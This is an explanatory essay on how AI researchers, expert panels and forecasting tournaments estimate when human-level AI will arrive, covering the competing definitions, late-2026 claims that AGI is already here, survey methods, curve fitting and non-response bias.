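# How forecasters justify high confidence in eventual human-level AI, and the objections

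## What is being claimed, and what counts as human-level AI

Human-level artificial intelligence is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive work, such as drafting contracts, debugging programs and planning experiments. Computer scientists have pursued it since the 1950s, and forecasters now routinely estimate how likely success is and when it will come. Many expert panels and forecasting groups put the chance of human-level AI by 2100 at roughly 75 to 90 per cent, often on the condition that no catastrophe stops research first. The claim is that people will very probably build human-level AI if nothing cuts research short.

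The "if" covers disinclination and active prevention as well as disaster. The philosopher David Chalmers calls these "defeaters", his word for anything that keeps people from using their capacity to build such a system.

### Four claims that often run together

Disputes about human-level AI tend to mix four claims:

1. It is possible in principle: no law of nature or logic rules it out.
2. It will happen eventually, at some unspecified date.
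3. It will happen by 2100.
4. It will happen soon, say within ten years.

Anyone who accepts the fourth claim must also accept the other three, because a human-level AI that exists in 2035 also exists before 2100 and is possible. The weaker claims don't imply the stronger ones, so someone can be confident that human-level AI will eventually exist and still think it unlikely by 2035.

The same goes for AI. A researcher might believe that human-level AI needs three more discoveries, that they must come one after another, and that each takes twenty years on average, with the same chance of success in every year. She would expect to wait about sixty years, and would put the chance of human-level AI at between 1 and 2 per cent within ten years and about 70 per cent by 2100. If she is also sure that people will keep looking, she would put the chance that it eventually arrives at close to 100 per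 cent. Neither "sceptic" nor "enthusiast" describes her well, because she is confident of the second claim and dismissive of the fourth.

The same evidence can affect these claims differently. If today's language models stopped improving, the fourth claim would be much weaker, the third somewhat weaker, and the first unaffected. The existence of the human brain is highly relevant to the first claim but does not show what will happen by 2035.

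### How to read a forecast

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Someone with a credence of 80 per cent in rain thinks rain is four times as likely as no rain. For an event with an unknown date, forecasters usually give cumulative probabilities. A cumulative probability is the chance that the event has happened by a certain year, so it never falls as the year gets later. A percentile is the year by which the cumulative probability reaches a given level. If a forecaster's 25th percentile is 2039, she gives a 25 per cent chance that the event happens by 2039. The 50th percentile, or median, is the year by which she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.

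*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2100. The paper also gives chances for earlier dates, assuming that AGI does arrive before 2100. These are 25 per cent by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Multiplying them by 0.8 gives overall chances of 20, 40 and 60 per cent.

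| By | Chance, if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

A headline saying "experts expect AGI by 2050" would therefore mislead, because on these figures the overall chance by 2050 is 40 per cent and passes 50 per cent only in the late 2050s. The 20 per cent not assigned to arrival by 2100 covers both later arrival and no arrival ever, which the panel's question does not separate. A forecaster who gave more than half of her probability to "never" would have no overall median date.

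"Median" also has two meanings here. The median expert is the person whose answer falls in the middle when the panel's answers are ranked, while the median year is the middle of one person's probability distribution over dates. Strictly, the table describes a hypothetical panellist who gave the middle answer to every question.

### The definitions

The forecasts do not all predict the same thing, so these figures mean little without knowing what each one refers to. An early survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, begun in 2012, used the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). It defined this as machines able to practise "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", as quoted in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026).

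Later surveys kept the term HLMI but defined it more strictly. Since 2016 it has meant that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) used that wording in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and told the AI researchers they surveyed to consider whether such machines would be feasible, regardless of whether anyone adopted them. They asked a separate group about the full automation of labour, when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions excluded work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

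| Term | What the machines must do | Physical work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2012 wording | Most professions, at least as well as a typical person | Counts where a profession needs it | No limit |
| AGI, LEAP 2026 | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its useful non-physical tasks | Does not count | At most five times human labour |
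| HLMI, wording since 2016 | Every task, better than human workers | Counts, read literally | Below human labour |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation, better than human workers | Counts | Below human labour |
| Transformative AI | Change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did | No rule | No rule |

The first four rows run roughly from easier to harder. The 2012 wording is the mildest because it is qualified by "most" and "typical". LEAP's definition of AGI requires far more skill, but it excludes manual work and allows the machine to cost more than the person it outperforms. The later HLMI wording and full automation make neither exception. As defined, those two are nearly the same event, since machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. Yet the respondents to Grace and colleagues gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation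 by 2116. Part of the reason may be that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption.

The definitions can classify the same system differently. Imagine a system that runs in a data centre, is on sale to anyone, and does the work of accountants, lawyers, programmers and every other desk occupation better than 90% of the people in each. It costs three times their wages and cannot install the wiring in a new house. This system is AGI by LEAP's definition but not HLMI by the surveys' current definition, because it costs more than human workers and, even at a lower price, could not do the wiring. It might not satisfy the 2012 wording either, if more than half of all professions require manual work, so the order of the definitions is only rough.

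Conversely, labour could be fully automated without any single system being general, for example by ten thousand specialised devices that are each good at one trade. LEAP's definition concerns a single commercially available system, whereas the surveys refer to "machines" in the plural.

Transformative AI is defined by its consequences, so it does not belong on this ladder. A narrow system that revolutionised energy or medicine might qualify early, while a fully human-level system that governments kept in a laboratory would not qualify. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: the first existence of a capability, its deployment in ordinary products, and measurable change in society. The gaps between stages can be long. Productivity across American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity, although software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million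 users within two months. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right.

Even careful readers confuse the definitions. Sarma and colleagues report the 69-year gap between HLMI and full automation alongside the 2012 definition of HLMI, although the respondents had answered a question that used the stricter one. The direction of such a mistake matters because the probability of reaching a harder target is a minimum for an easier one. Even odds of "every task" by 2047 therefore imply at least even odds of "most professions" by then, but LEAP's 80 per cent isn't a minimum for the probability of robots that can wire a house.

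### Has it already arrived?

By late 2026 the question is no longer eccentric. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and presented it as the world's best model at operating a computer. The ARC Prize Foundation tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments in which the player has to work out the goal without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9 per cent when the software also preserved its internal reasoning between requests. On 96 per cent of levels it needed fewer actions than the median human tester.

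Its scores on other tests are uneven. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line. In November 2026 other AI systems helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the prime numbers, and a computer checked the proof. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), human researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results.

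Two industry leaders have announced that AGI is here. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote in September that "AGI has arrived". *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that he had made much the same announcement six months earlier, before Astra existed. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI, "I do think we're there". The AGI Society points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called AGI "almost this blurry thing". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has dismissed the term as irrelevant marketing. These announcements are worth little as evidence about forecasts, since nobody can check them without a definition or a test.

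Four academics at the University of California San Diego made a more careful case that AI already has human-level intelligence, seven months before Astra. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment in *Nature*, defines general intelligence as breadth across many domains with real depth in each. The definition does not require perfection, mastery of everything, a humanlike mind or superhuman ability, because no individual person would pass on those terms. Erika Johnson, writing for the university, describes the academics' three tiers of evidence: conversation good enough for a Turing test, expert performance such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving, and revolutionary discovery. They judged that the leading models had met the first two, and few humans meet the third.

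This argument rests mostly on the comparison with one individual. No single person can do every job, so a machine can equal one person and remain far from the surveys' "every task". The authors also hold that intelligence does not require autonomy, while the definition in OpenAI's charter requires "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most work of economic value. A model that only answers questions could therefore meet the authors' standard without meeting OpenAI's.

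Philosophers objected at once in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Daniel Story pointed out that the comment under discussion starts from a system able to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", then dismisses bodily skills as an anthropocentric demand, although its starting definition was itself framed around humans. Tim Maudlin argued that a large enough look-up table could give all the right answers at a keyboard without having any intelligence, so how a system produces its output matters too. This is a serious point about intelligence, but it doesn't affect the forecasts, because a look-up table that did every job better and more cheaply than people would be HLMI by the surveys' definition.

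Much the same holds for two veterans of AGI research whom Musser interviewed in September 2026 for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Joscha Bach does not apply the term to systems that must read the whole internet to learn what people learn from far less. Ben Goertzel finds that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. The surveys' definitions set no conditions on how a machine learned, though one that learned wastefully might be too expensive to meet them. In the same article, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google instead dates AGI to the first large language models. He treats generality and skill as separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator can be superhuman but narrow, and the early language models were general despite being clumsy.

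Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales used a much stricter standard, which requires all human cognitive capabilities. He said in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that he was very confident Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. One such failure would be enough for Astra to miss his standard. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues use a more graded standard, scoring models against a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains. They scored GPT-5, a 2025 model, at 57 per cent and found that long-term memory was a particular weakness.

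Others reject the question. Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that the term has no precise meaning and that its definitions suit whoever is raising the money. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney denies that Astra is AGI because no definition or measure is stable enough to judge it by. She asks which humans "smarter than humans" refers to, and at what tasks. This criticism is hard to answer when applied to Huang's and Brockman's claims. It has less force against the forecasters' definitions, which specify the comparison group, the tasks and the price. But it still partly applies to them, since LEAP's question depends on whether most of its own panellists will agree that AGI exists, a vote used because nobody has a test.

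None of the arguments for arrival depends on HLMI in its current wording or on full automation of labour. LEAP's experts answered in April and May 2026, before Astra. On their definition, the median expert still thought AGI was more likely than not to be over two decades away.

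## How surveys of AI researchers arrive at their figures

LEAP questions a standing panel, but the older and better-known figures come from one-off surveys of people who publish research on AI. Press reports usually quote only the year by which each survey's combined forecast reaches 50 per cent. This median year is little help in judging whether human-level AI will arrive by 2100, or at all. That requires the upper part of the forecast curve, which depends a good deal on how the surveyors processed the answers.

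### Who gets an invitation and who answers

Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that Müller had organised in Thessaloniki (49 per cent answered), participants in two Oxford conferences on AGI and its risks (65 per cent), members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence (10 per cent) and the hundred most-cited living authors in the field (29 per cent). They received 170 answers to 549 invitations, though some people belonged to more than one group and were counted in each.

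Later surveys went instead to researchers who had recently published at the main machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey sent to everyone with a paper at the 2015 meetings of the two leading conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey sent to those who had published at the 2018 meetings. It also went to the 352 people who had answered the earlier survey in 2016, to see whether their views had changed. Grace and colleagues repeated their survey in 2022 with a random half of those who had published at the same two conferences, and in October 2023 with researchers who had published in six conferences and journals.

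| Survey | Invited | Answered | Forecasts of HLMI | 50% by | 80% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 549 | 170 (31%) | 170 | 2040 | Not asked | 2075 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 1,634 | 352 (21%) | 259 | 2061 | 2086 (refitted) | 2106 (refitted) |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019, new sample | 2,652 | 524 (20%) | 289 | 2060 | 2088 | 2107 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019, re-contacted | 352 | 84 (24%) | 49 | 2076 | 2111 | 2134 |
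| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | About 4,300 | 738 (17%) | 461 | 2060 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 (15%) | 1,714 | 2047 | Not stated | Not stated |

Grace and her colleagues state only the 10 and 50 per cent years for their own surveys. The 80 and 90 per cent years in the 2016 row come from Zhang and colleagues, who reanalysed the 2016 data with their own method and got a median of 2058 instead of 2061. Interpolating between the last two columns gives a chance of HLMI by 2100 of about 87 per cent for Zhang and colleagues' new sample, about the same for the 2016 sample, and about 72 per cent for the re-contacted researchers. The claim that experts give human-level AI a 75 to 90 per cent chance this century is based on numbers like these.

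The rows do not all describe the same event. Müller and Bostrom used the mild "most professions" wording. The new sample of 2019 forecast when machines would collectively do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, but the machines did not have to be cheaper. These respondents were also not told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", an instruction every other row includes. The re-contacted researchers were given the strict wording of 2016, so the two groups whose forecasts differ by 27 years, 2107 and 2134, were forecasting different events.

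It isn't clear that the choice of target affected the answers much. An easier target should come sooner, yet the median year for the milder 2019 wording was two years later than the refitted median for the strict 2016 wording. Respondents may be reacting to the general idea of human-level AI more than to the definition they were given. The year by which the re-contacted group gave human-level AI a 90 per cent chance moved from 2105 to 2134 in three years, but the group had only 49 people, and Zhang and colleagues could not distinguish the shift from chance.

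The latest round dates from October 2023, although the final paper came out two years later. Its respondents had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4 but none of the models that people now call AGI. The earlier rows show that, well before the recent progress, researchers were confident that human-level AI would eventually arrive. Those rows are poor evidence of what researchers believe in late 2026.

Opinion can also change quickly. The median year for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in the little over a year to October 2023. Surveying more conferences did not cause the shift, since authors from the added venues gave a date for HLMI within about three months of the others' date.

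### Two forms of the same question

Since 2016 the surveyors have randomly assigned respondents to one of two forms of each question. In the fixed-probabilities form, respondents state in how many years the chance of HLMI will reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. In the fixed-years form, they state how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. (Other questions used 50 years. The first survey used 40 here by mistake, and Grace and colleagues kept it for consistency.) In both forms, respondents give three points on a probability curve, so a person with settled beliefs would describe the same curve either way.

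In practice, the fixed-years form produces much later dates. In 2023, respondents given this form put the chance of HLMI at 50 per cent by 2057, while those given the fixed-probabilities form put it at 50 per cent by 2040. The published median of 2047 combines the two groups' answers. The discrepancy was even larger in the small re-contacted sample of 2019. The 27 people given the fixed-probabilities form gave a median of 40 years for the chance to reach 50 per cent, but the 22 given the fixed-years form gave a median chance of 10 per cent within 40 years.

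The effect has appeared in every round of the survey, and nobody knows which form of the question gives better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues weight the two equally. That is reasonable, but it means the exact median year deserves little trust.

The fixed-years form has another drawback for forecasts up to 2100, because people who answered it in 2023 gave no opinion about any date after 2063. As a result, about half of the combined forecast for the last third of the century is extrapolated from answers about earlier decades. The fixed-probabilities form reaches further, but it has its own bias, because asking for the year when the probability reaches 90 per cent suggests that there is such a year.

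### From three answers to one curve

Three points are not a forecast for every year, so the surveyors fit a curve to them. They use the cumulative gamma distribution, which gives the chance that an event has happened within t years as

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

Here Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve end at 1. The scale θ stretches the curve along the time axis, and the shape k controls how it rises. When k is 1, the chance that the event happens in a given year, if it has not happened already, stays the same from year to year. When k is 2, this chance starts near zero and grows. For each respondent, a computer searches for the k and θ that minimise the sum of squared differences between the curve and the three answers.

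The next step is to combine hundreds of curves into one. Grace and her colleagues take the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. Zhang and colleagues instead take the median k and the median θ and draw a single gamma curve from them. They had planned to use the mean but switched because earlier research suggested that medians forecast better and are less affected by outliers. When they computed both, the 50 per cent years hardly differed, but the median method gave a steeper curve, which reaches 90 per cent sooner. The years 2107 and 2134 in the table would therefore probably be later with the mean.

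Both methods fit gamma curves, which climb towards 100 per cent over time whatever the values of k and θ. A curve can climb very slowly, but it cannot level off at 60 or 95 per cent. Both methods therefore treat every respondent as believing that HLMI is certain to arrive eventually. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is "strictly speaking of course not true", and suspect that it accounts for part of the steepness of their curves.

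### A worked example with one sceptic

Suppose three researchers answer the fixed-probabilities form in 2023.

| | 10% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 8 years | 25 years | 58 years |
| Ben | 16 years | 50 years | 117 years |
| Carla | Never | Never | Never |

A gamma curve with k = 2 fits Asha's and Ben's answers almost perfectly, with θ = 15 for Asha and θ = 30 for Ben. For k = 2 the formula simplifies to F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ)e^(−t/θ). Setting t to 77 years gives the chance by 2100, which is 96 per cent for Asha and 73 per cent for Ben. Carla's answers contain no numbers to fit, so the group result depends on how the surveyors handle her answers.

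Müller and Bostrom took the median of the years that people named, leaving out answers of "never" and fitting no curves. Without Carla's "never", the median of 58 and 117 years is about 88, so they would report a 90 per cent chance by 2111. If they had counted her answer as later than everyone else's, the median would have been Ben's answer of 2140.

In 2023 Grace and colleagues replaced "never" with 100 million years, so we can treat Carla's curve as flat at zero over any period of practical interest. The mean of the three curves is then 56 per cent in 2100, against 85 per cent without her, and it levels off at about 67 per cent. Mathematically, it starts rising again after some millions of years. The mean is a fair summary of a group in which one person in three is certain that HLMI will never come, and the gamma curve distorts it little.

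The median method represents Carla's view less well. If her answer is again counted as 100 million years, the middle values are k = 2 and θ = 30. These are Ben's values, so the group's curve is the same as his. Including Carla makes the forecast later, but the curve does not reflect her belief that HLMI will never come.

| Treatment of Carla | Chance by 2100 | 90% by | Chance in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
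| Leave her out, take the median year | No curve | 2111 | Not shown |
| Enter 100 million years, average the curves | 56% | Not for millions of years | About 67% |
| Enter 100 million years, take the median k and θ | 73% | 2140 | 100% |

Suppose Carla instead thinks the chance of HLMI will rise to 40 per cent and stop there, because she puts the other 60 per cent on "never". On the fixed-years form, she answers 10 per cent within 10 years, 19 per cent within 20 and 34 per cent within 40. A gamma curve with k = 1 and θ = 95 passes through all three points, but it continues to 56 per cent in 2100 and 88 per cent in 2223, far above her limit of 40 per cent. A rule for handling the word "never" can't correct this, because she didn't write it. Partial doubt like hers is probably much more common than outright denial, and the fixed-years form gives respondents no way to express it.

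### How many people chose "never"

Müller and Bostrom offered a "never" box beside each of the three probabilities. Two respondents (1.2 per cent) ticked it for the 10 per cent probability, seven (4.1 per cent) for the 50 per cent probability and 28 (16.5 per cent) for the 90 per cent probability.

Ticking the box at 90 per cent means that the respondent's credence in HLMI will never get that high, though she might still think HLMI likely. Read this way, the boxes are the most direct evidence in any of these surveys about whether HLMI will eventually arrive, and they don't depend on a fitted curve. About five respondents in six thought that the chance would reach 90 per cent at some date, given that science continues undisturbed, and 96 per cent thought it would reach at least 50.

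The year 2075 is the median answer of the 142 people who named a year, and it leaves out the 28 who did not. If those 28 count as later than everyone else, the median of all 170 falls at about the 60th percentile of the 142 answers, so the 90 per cent year for the whole group is 2075 or later.

Some respondents appear to have ticked boxes carelessly. In an earlier question about promising research approaches, 17.8 per cent selected the option that no method will ever contribute to HLMI. If they meant it, they should all have ticked "never" at the 10 per cent mark as well, but only two people did.

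A differently worded poll produced far more doubt. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, held for the fiftieth anniversary of the meeting that founded the field, the organisers asked when machines would at the earliest simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". According to the votes, which Müller and Bostrom obtained and printed, 50 of 123 people (41 per cent) chose "never" and another 50 chose more than fifty years. Many in the room were prominent AI researchers, so ignorance of the field doesn't explain the result. The wording may explain it, because "every other aspect of human intelligence" could include understanding or experience, whereas HLMI concerns only what machines can do at work. The two polls were also six years apart and had different audiences. Still, the difference in results is a reason not to treat the low count from 2012 and 2013 as a fixed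 fact about experts.

The later surveys had no "never" box, but some respondents typed "never" or "infinity" into the field for years anyway. Grace and colleagues recoded these answers without reporting how many there were. In 2022 they substituted the latest year any other respondent gave, and in 2023 they used 100 million years. They found that the exact size of the number did not affect the results.

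### HLMI by 2047, full automation by 2116

The two median years from the 2023 survey contradict each other. Machines that can do every task can do every job, so full automation cannot come later than HLMI and must be at least as likely by any given year. The respondents gave it a far lower probability, even in the near term. By their estimates, the chance of HLMI reaches 10 per cent in 2027, but the chance of full automation does not reach that level until 2037.

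Respondents were randomly assigned to estimate when either HLMI (1,714 people) or full automation (774 people) would arrive, so no individual necessarily gave contradictory answers. But two large random groups from one population should hold much the same beliefs on average. A small sample can't explain the gap either, since it was 77 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause. Besides the assumption of undisturbed science, which came only with the HLMI question, they offer several possible explanations. Some respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Others may have estimated when the machines would be adopted, although the instructions told them to consider only feasibility. Finally, the respondents who were asked about full automation had first estimated when the work of truck drivers,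 surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and had then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought to mind obstacles that a question about "every task" does not.

Other answers fit this last explanation. Respondents to the same survey gave later dates for automating surgeons and AI researchers than for HLMI, although HLMI includes everything that people in those jobs do. They expected a machine to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics in 27 years, but to do every task, including solving such problems, in 24. When asked to name one of the last occupations to be automated, they most often chose occupations in computing and mathematics, close to their own work. Concrete questions about difficult jobs seem to produce later dates than an abstract question about all tasks at once.

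Grace and colleagues tried a third approach, asking each respondent what fraction of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Extending those rates in a straight line gave a median of 19 years to human level, close to the 24 years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and far from the 93 for full automation. This supports the earlier date only weakly, because respondents judged the areas they knew. Machines can't do every task until the slowest area reaches human level, and that may be an area nobody in the sample works on.

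On the full-automation question, the combined forecast is still below 50 per cent in 2100, so for claims about this century the same survey can support the figure of 75 to 90 per cent or undermine it, depending on which question one quotes. The claim that human-level AI will arrive eventually has stronger support. Even on the less favourable wording, the median answers in 2016 were a 10 per cent chance of full automation in 50 years, 50 per cent in 100 years and 90 per cent in 200 years, or around 2216.

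### Who is missing

People who consider human-level AI a confused idea may not answer a survey about it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of the field since the 1960s and a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, refused to take part in Müller and Bostrom's survey, and they printed his reply: "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Their invitation to the most-cited authors, however, had asked people to answer especially if they found the exercise misguided.

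To find out what the majority who had not responded thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random from the Thessaloniki and most-cited groups and urged them by personal email to answer. Three did. The two from the most-cited group expected HLMI sooner than their group's median, while the participant from Thessaloniki put the year by which HLMI was 90 per cent likely 169 years later than the Thessaloniki group did. Müller and Bostrom concluded that they had found no support for the worry about non-respondents, but acknowledged that the sample was too small for confidence. The check does not settle the question, because the other 25 still did not answer.

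Their choice of conferences is open to the same suspicion. Of the 170 answers, 115 came from events that one or both of them had organised or hosted. The 72 from the AGI conferences came from people who, in Müller and Bostrom's own description, are committed to the pursuit of general AI. The results by group allow a check:

| Group | Answers | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences | 72 | 2040 | 2065 |
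| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Greek Association for AI | 26 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most-cited authors | 29 | 2050 | 2070 |

The AGI enthusiasts were the most optimistic, and without them the median year would have been close to 2050. They affected the 90 per cent year less. The most-cited authors, who had no particular tie to the organisers, put it at 2070, five years earlier than the whole sample did.

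The later surveys reduced this problem by changing how they recruited respondents. In 2023 the invitations described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so sceptics about HLMI had no obvious reason to decline unless they followed the links to earlier surveys. Grace and her colleagues also tested a 50-dollar payment on a pilot group, found that it substantially raised the response rate, and offered it to everyone. Only 7.6 per cent of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI might arrive, which suggests that enthusiasts were not heavily overrepresented, but also means that most of the forecasts came from people who had thought less about the question.

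In three of the surveys the researchers also compared respondents with a random sample of those who ignored the invitation:

- In 2016 respondents had 2,741 citations on average and non-respondents 4,528. Respondents had also spent fewer years in the field.
- In 2019 a third of respondents were still doctoral students, against a fifth of non-respondents.
- In 2023 authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69 per cent as likely to answer as the average invitee, and people working in industry were also under-represented.

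The samples thus lean towards junior academics. This probably has little effect on the forecasts, because neither citations nor years in the field predicted a respondent's date for HLMI in 2016 or 2023. Region did predict it. In 2016, people with a first degree from Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with a first degree from North America. In 2023 the Asian group's forecast was still 11 years earlier than everyone else's. Researchers in Asia were somewhat less likely than average to respond in 2023, which alone would have made the combined forecast slightly too late.

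None of these comparisons can detect a difference of opinion, since a researcher who agrees with Dreyfus may have as many citations as one who doesn't. Response rates to individual questions are a better indication. In 2023, on average, 96 per cent of those who saw a question answered it, which leaves little room for sceptics who skipped HLMI in protest. The 2019 survey is less reassuring, because 214 of its 524 respondents gave no answer to the forecasting questions. A technical error had removed some questions from part of the sample, so many of the 214 may not have been shown them. But the forecasts for HLMI in the new sample come from only 289 people, about 11 per cent of those whom Zhang and colleagues invited.

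## What forecasting tournaments and expert panels report

Most of the researchers in those surveys had given little thought to when HLMI might arrive, and they faced no penalty for a careless answer. Three other exercises tried to get more considered estimates. A 2022 tournament brought experts together with superforecasters, people who had been among the most accurate in earlier, mostly short-range forecasting contests, and paid them for good work. Also in 2022, a small group of successful forecasters called Samotsvety pooled its members' estimates. LEAP surveyed its standing panel in the spring of 2026. The three exercises produced similar figures for 2100, although they forecast different events.

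| Exercise and group | Answers | Event | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | 27–32 | Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 20.5% | 75% |
| 2022 tournament, all experts | 12–15 | Same | 45.5% | 85% |
| 2022 tournament, AI experts only | 5 | Same | 46% | 87% |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | 11 | Transformative AI, if no catastrophe comes first | Not asked | 81% |
| LEAP 2026, experts | At least 264 with the row below | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 40% | 80% |
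| LEAP 2026, superforecasters | See above | Same | 40% by 2047 | 80% |

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs LEAP, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or threats to humanity in general. Participants forecast alone and in teams over four stages. The teams wrote summaries of their arguments, and good summaries won prizes. Hadshar reports the results on AI in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

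The question about AGI asked for the probability that Bostrom, the philosopher who ran the 2012 survey with Müller, would affirm its existence by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Few participants answered it. The figure of 87 per cent comes from five people, so one changed answer could have moved it noticeably. The spread of those five answers roughly tripled during the tournament, while the superforecasters' spread shrank by 42 per cent.

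The experts were unusual in other ways. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 51 per cent of them dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about advanced AI is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. This makes the superforecasters' 75 per cent harder to attribute to the movement's influence.

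A forecast made in 2022 about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward the forecaster, so for its long-range questions the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what other participants will forecast. Suppose you earn more the closer you come to the others' median for AGI by 2100. You can't see their answers, but you know that they are also trying to predict yours. If you expect them to aim for accuracy, your best guess is the most accurate forecast you can make. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes that answer as a Schelling point, which is one that people converge on without arranging it beforehand.

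Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the idea in *Reciprocal Scoring* by randomly assigning forecasters to different methods. Those who predicted other forecasters' answers were as accurate as those who predicted checkable outcomes under a conventional scoring rule, and both groups beat a control group. This is good evidence for questions that somebody can check, but it is weaker for AGI by 2100, because forecasters who all make the same mistake score as well as they would if they were all right. The participants also talked to each other for months, so they could learn what the others believed without learning anything about AI.

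Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the specialists and the superforecasters disagreed about threats to humanity and that neither group materially changed the other's views, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

### What the teams wrote

In the written summaries, forecasters who put AGI at 75 per cent or more mainly cited recent progress. One team listed advances over the previous five years in vision, speech, language, planning and robotics. Another thought more data and computing power alone would probably not remove every bottleneck, but saw a fair chance that they would. It added that "not all bottlenecks need to be overcome" for AGI to arrive this century. The boldest forecaster gave 55 per cent by 2030 and 100 per cent by 2050, and thought the most likely obstacle was a catastrophe unrelated to AI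 that set humanity back by years or decades.

Doubters replied that AI had seen about 75 years of optimistic predictions, and that the optimists were extrapolating from a year or two of impressive models. They expected the last part of the work to be the hardest. One team wrote that the first 90 per cent of the driverless car problem had taken about 10 per cent of the work. Doubters also worried about training data, since nobody has digitised most of what people do. Several teams expected that AGI would need at least one new breakthrough, and it is very hard to predict when breakthroughs will happen. Some argued that skill at separate tasks would not generalise, but others pointed to Gato, a DeepMind model that already handled many unrelated tasks.

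Nearly all of this concerns how soon AGI will arrive. Someone who thinks AGI needs another breakthrough has a reason to expect it later, but may still expect it. The team that most plainly doubted computing power called AGI more complicated, "though not impossible". Another team cited past over-optimism to defend forecasts near zero for 2030 and between 15 and 40 per cent for 2050, but still gave about 70 per cent for 2100.

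The teams said less about what might prevent AGI. They mentioned human extinction, deliberate restrictions on AI, and undiscovered theoretical barriers. One team cited Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a simulation, and added that whoever runs it might block us from building full AI. Teams listed war as a factor both for and against AGI, because it could start an arms race or halt research. None of the summaries contains an argument that AGI is impossible.

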